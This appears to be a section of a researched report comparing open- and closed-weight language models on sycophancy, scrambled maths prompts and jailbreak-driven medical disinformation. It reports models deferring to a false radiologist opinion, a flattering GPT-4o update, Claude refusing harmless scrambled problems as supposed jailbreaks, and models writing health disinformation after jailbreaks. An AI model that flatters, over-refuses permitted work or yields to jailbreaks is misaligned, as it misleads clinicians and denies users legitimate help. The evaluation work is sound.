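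Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, used a similar design with 200 dental and facial cases. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, whose developer publishes its weights, and four closed-weight models (ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They gave each model every case three times in separate sessions: once without a hint, once with a sentence linking the finding to a wrong diagnosis, and once with a sentence attributing that diagnosis to a radiologist.

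The models got between 53.5% and 65.0% of the diagnoses right without a hint, and between 28.5% and 44.0% when given the radiologist's supposed opinion. Every model therefore lost at least 9.5 points, the gap between the lowest score without the opinion and the highest score with it. Under pressure, DeepSeek's accuracy was within 15.5 points of every closed-weight model's. The models were no less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so their stated confidence wouldn't have helped a dentist spot the errors.

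Geduk and colleagues wrote the cases in Turkish, used the standard web interfaces and left the optional reasoning modes off. These choices could affect the results, but they applied to all five models. The researchers, who are radiologists, asked each question only once because they wanted to know what colleagues would see in ordinary use.

The largest difference between open-weight and closed-weight models comes from Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. It simulates 30 conversations in which an impressionable user develops increasingly strange beliefs, and scores how safely the model responds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

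The developer is a more likely explanation for R1-0528's low score than size or age, since R1-0528 is a very large model from the same year as the other two. OpenAI had a public reason to work on this problem before releasing GPT-5, because it had had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. R1-0528 also did very badly in the US government's jailbreak and hijacking tests, so its low score may reflect weaknesses in that model more than in open-weight models generally.

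Closed-weight models can be sycophantic too. Before GPT-5 was available, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and all of them except o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Anthropic had disabled some of the outer safeguards, so the weakness was in the models themselves.

A user can sometimes mislead a model just by expressing doubt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which reasoning models answered correctly, were simply told they were wrong, and then did markedly worse on their second attempt. Doubt can also lead a model to correct a real mistake. A benchmark that challenges only correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its mind, so testers should challenge wrong answers as well.

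### Images

The dental study is also the most relevant test of images. Half of its cases included an image, such as an X-ray, and half were text only. Overall, including an image made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often models adopted the wrong diagnosis, although its effect on sycophancy varied between models.

The same image appeared with and without the hint, and only the sentence beside it was false, so this isn't good evidence about misleading images. A doctored scan would test a different weakness. It is also unclear how well DeepSeek V3.2 could interpret the images, since V3.1 couldn't process images at all. If V3.2 relied mainly on the words around an image, it may have had less basis for rejecting a radiologist's opinion.

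### Altered wording

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains nothing false but the text is in an unusual form. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways. Some alterations reversed the words or sentences, some mixed two problems together, and others wrote the text back and forth across a grid. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the change. The mathematics stayed the same, and a person with pen and paper could recover the original.

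Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed-weight, compared with 47% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, both open-weight. Accuracy also fell by 52% for the third closed-weight model, Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it refused to work on scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the prompts as jailbreaks. If so, a defence against attacks made the model less useful on harmless problems. Including Claude raises the average drop for the closed-weight models from about 6% to 21%, even though a model that refuses a maths problem hasn't been misled by it.

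The open-weight models had several disadvantages unrelated to their open release. All five date from 2025 and have between 7 and 120 billion parameters, while the three closed-weight models were leading systems from 2026. The comparison included none of the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's or DeepSeek's. GPT-5.4 also ran at its highest reasoning setting. Answers were limited to about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and any that reached the limit counted as wrong. On one grid task, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and solved nothing, so it probably often reached the limit.

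Every model coped fairly well when the researchers replaced words with defined substitutes or added double negatives. The open-weight models failed mainly when the text was out of order or broken into single characters, which is hard for a system that reads text in fragments of several letters. Qwen3-30B and a 70B model from DeepSeek solved nothing on some of these tasks. Few people write questions this way, so the averages are less informative about everyday rewording than they seem.

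In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original wording but put several unrelated problems in one prompt. All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem than when given it alone, while the closed-weight models declined less. Since the decline affected both the 7B and the 120B models, Golikov and colleagues doubt that size explains it and instead attribute it to the way these models keep attending to their earlier work. This is the study's best evidence that something besides size separates the groups, although the closed-weight models are also newer.

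Gentler alterations produced a much smaller gap in an earlier comparison of models closer in age. In *ThinkBench* (2025), OpenAI's closed-weight o1 models and o3, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, and s1, a small open model, all scored only slightly lower on altered versions of AIME 2024 problems. Nearly every model lost more on older AIME problems. For example, o1-preview lost 11.2 points on the older problems and 3.3 on the 2024 ones. This is probably because the older problems had leaked into the training data, so models of both kinds were partly relying on memory.

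Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on worked answers from a larger one, is another possible confounder. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that all the distilled reasoning models it tested had large swings in accuracy across variations of the same simple problem. At least one of the five open-weight models in Golikov and colleagues' study, the 70B model from DeepSeek, is distilled. Distillation is common among small downloadable models, so it could make open-weight models look fragile as a group even if larger ones are not.

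Careful human edits can still make a fairly strong open-weight model fail more often. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts rewrote competition problems to exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answers. In one example, gpt-oss-120b's success rate fell from 70% to 20%. This result is not an average, and it doesn't include a comparison with GPT-5.

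### How the gaps compare with those under attack

In every jailbreak and agent test that covered many models, open-weight models did worse on average, by 17 to 36 points. The results for false claims, pressure and wording are less consistent. Llama 3 70B objected to false drug claims more often than three OpenAI models, and DeepSeek V3.2 was within 16 points of four closed-weight models under pressure from a supposed expert. Some models differed by 40 points or more on the scrambled maths problems and on Spiral-Bench.

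White-box access can't explain those large gaps, because nobody used the weights to design the questions. A missing filter is also unlikely to be the cause, since the only filter that seems to have affected the maths results made Claude's score worse. Differences in size, age or training must therefore be able to produce gaps as large as those found under attack. The same differences exist in most attack comparisons and could explain part of the gaps there too.

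Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot the same hospital records. Each model correctly diagnosed 30 of the 47 patients. The researchers then asked each model 50 times to write medical disinformation, such as an argument that smoking is healthy, and used jailbreaks if it refused. DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied 49 times and the Copilot model 35 times.

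Two models with equal diagnostic skill differed by 28 points when the test depended on refusing. Copilot may have had extra safeguards, and it refused more often than any other OpenAI service in the study, so the typical gap was smaller. Still, one would expect this pattern if closed-weight developers had invested more in refusals without making their models much better at noticing false statements.

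A stronger test would give the same pair of models, such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, both the drug questions and the harmful poems. If gpt-oss-120b did about as well as GPT-5 on the drug questions but much worse on the poems, general ability probably would not explain its weakness under attack. White-box access probably would not explain it either, if nobody had used the weights to write the poems. The remaining explanations would be differences in training against attacks and the safeguards around GPT-5.

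Mahmud Omar suggests that hospitals use the false claims from his group's study as a "stress test" for medical AI, HealthExec reports. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could run the test on the exact version it uses, and repeat it whenever the model or the system prompt changes.
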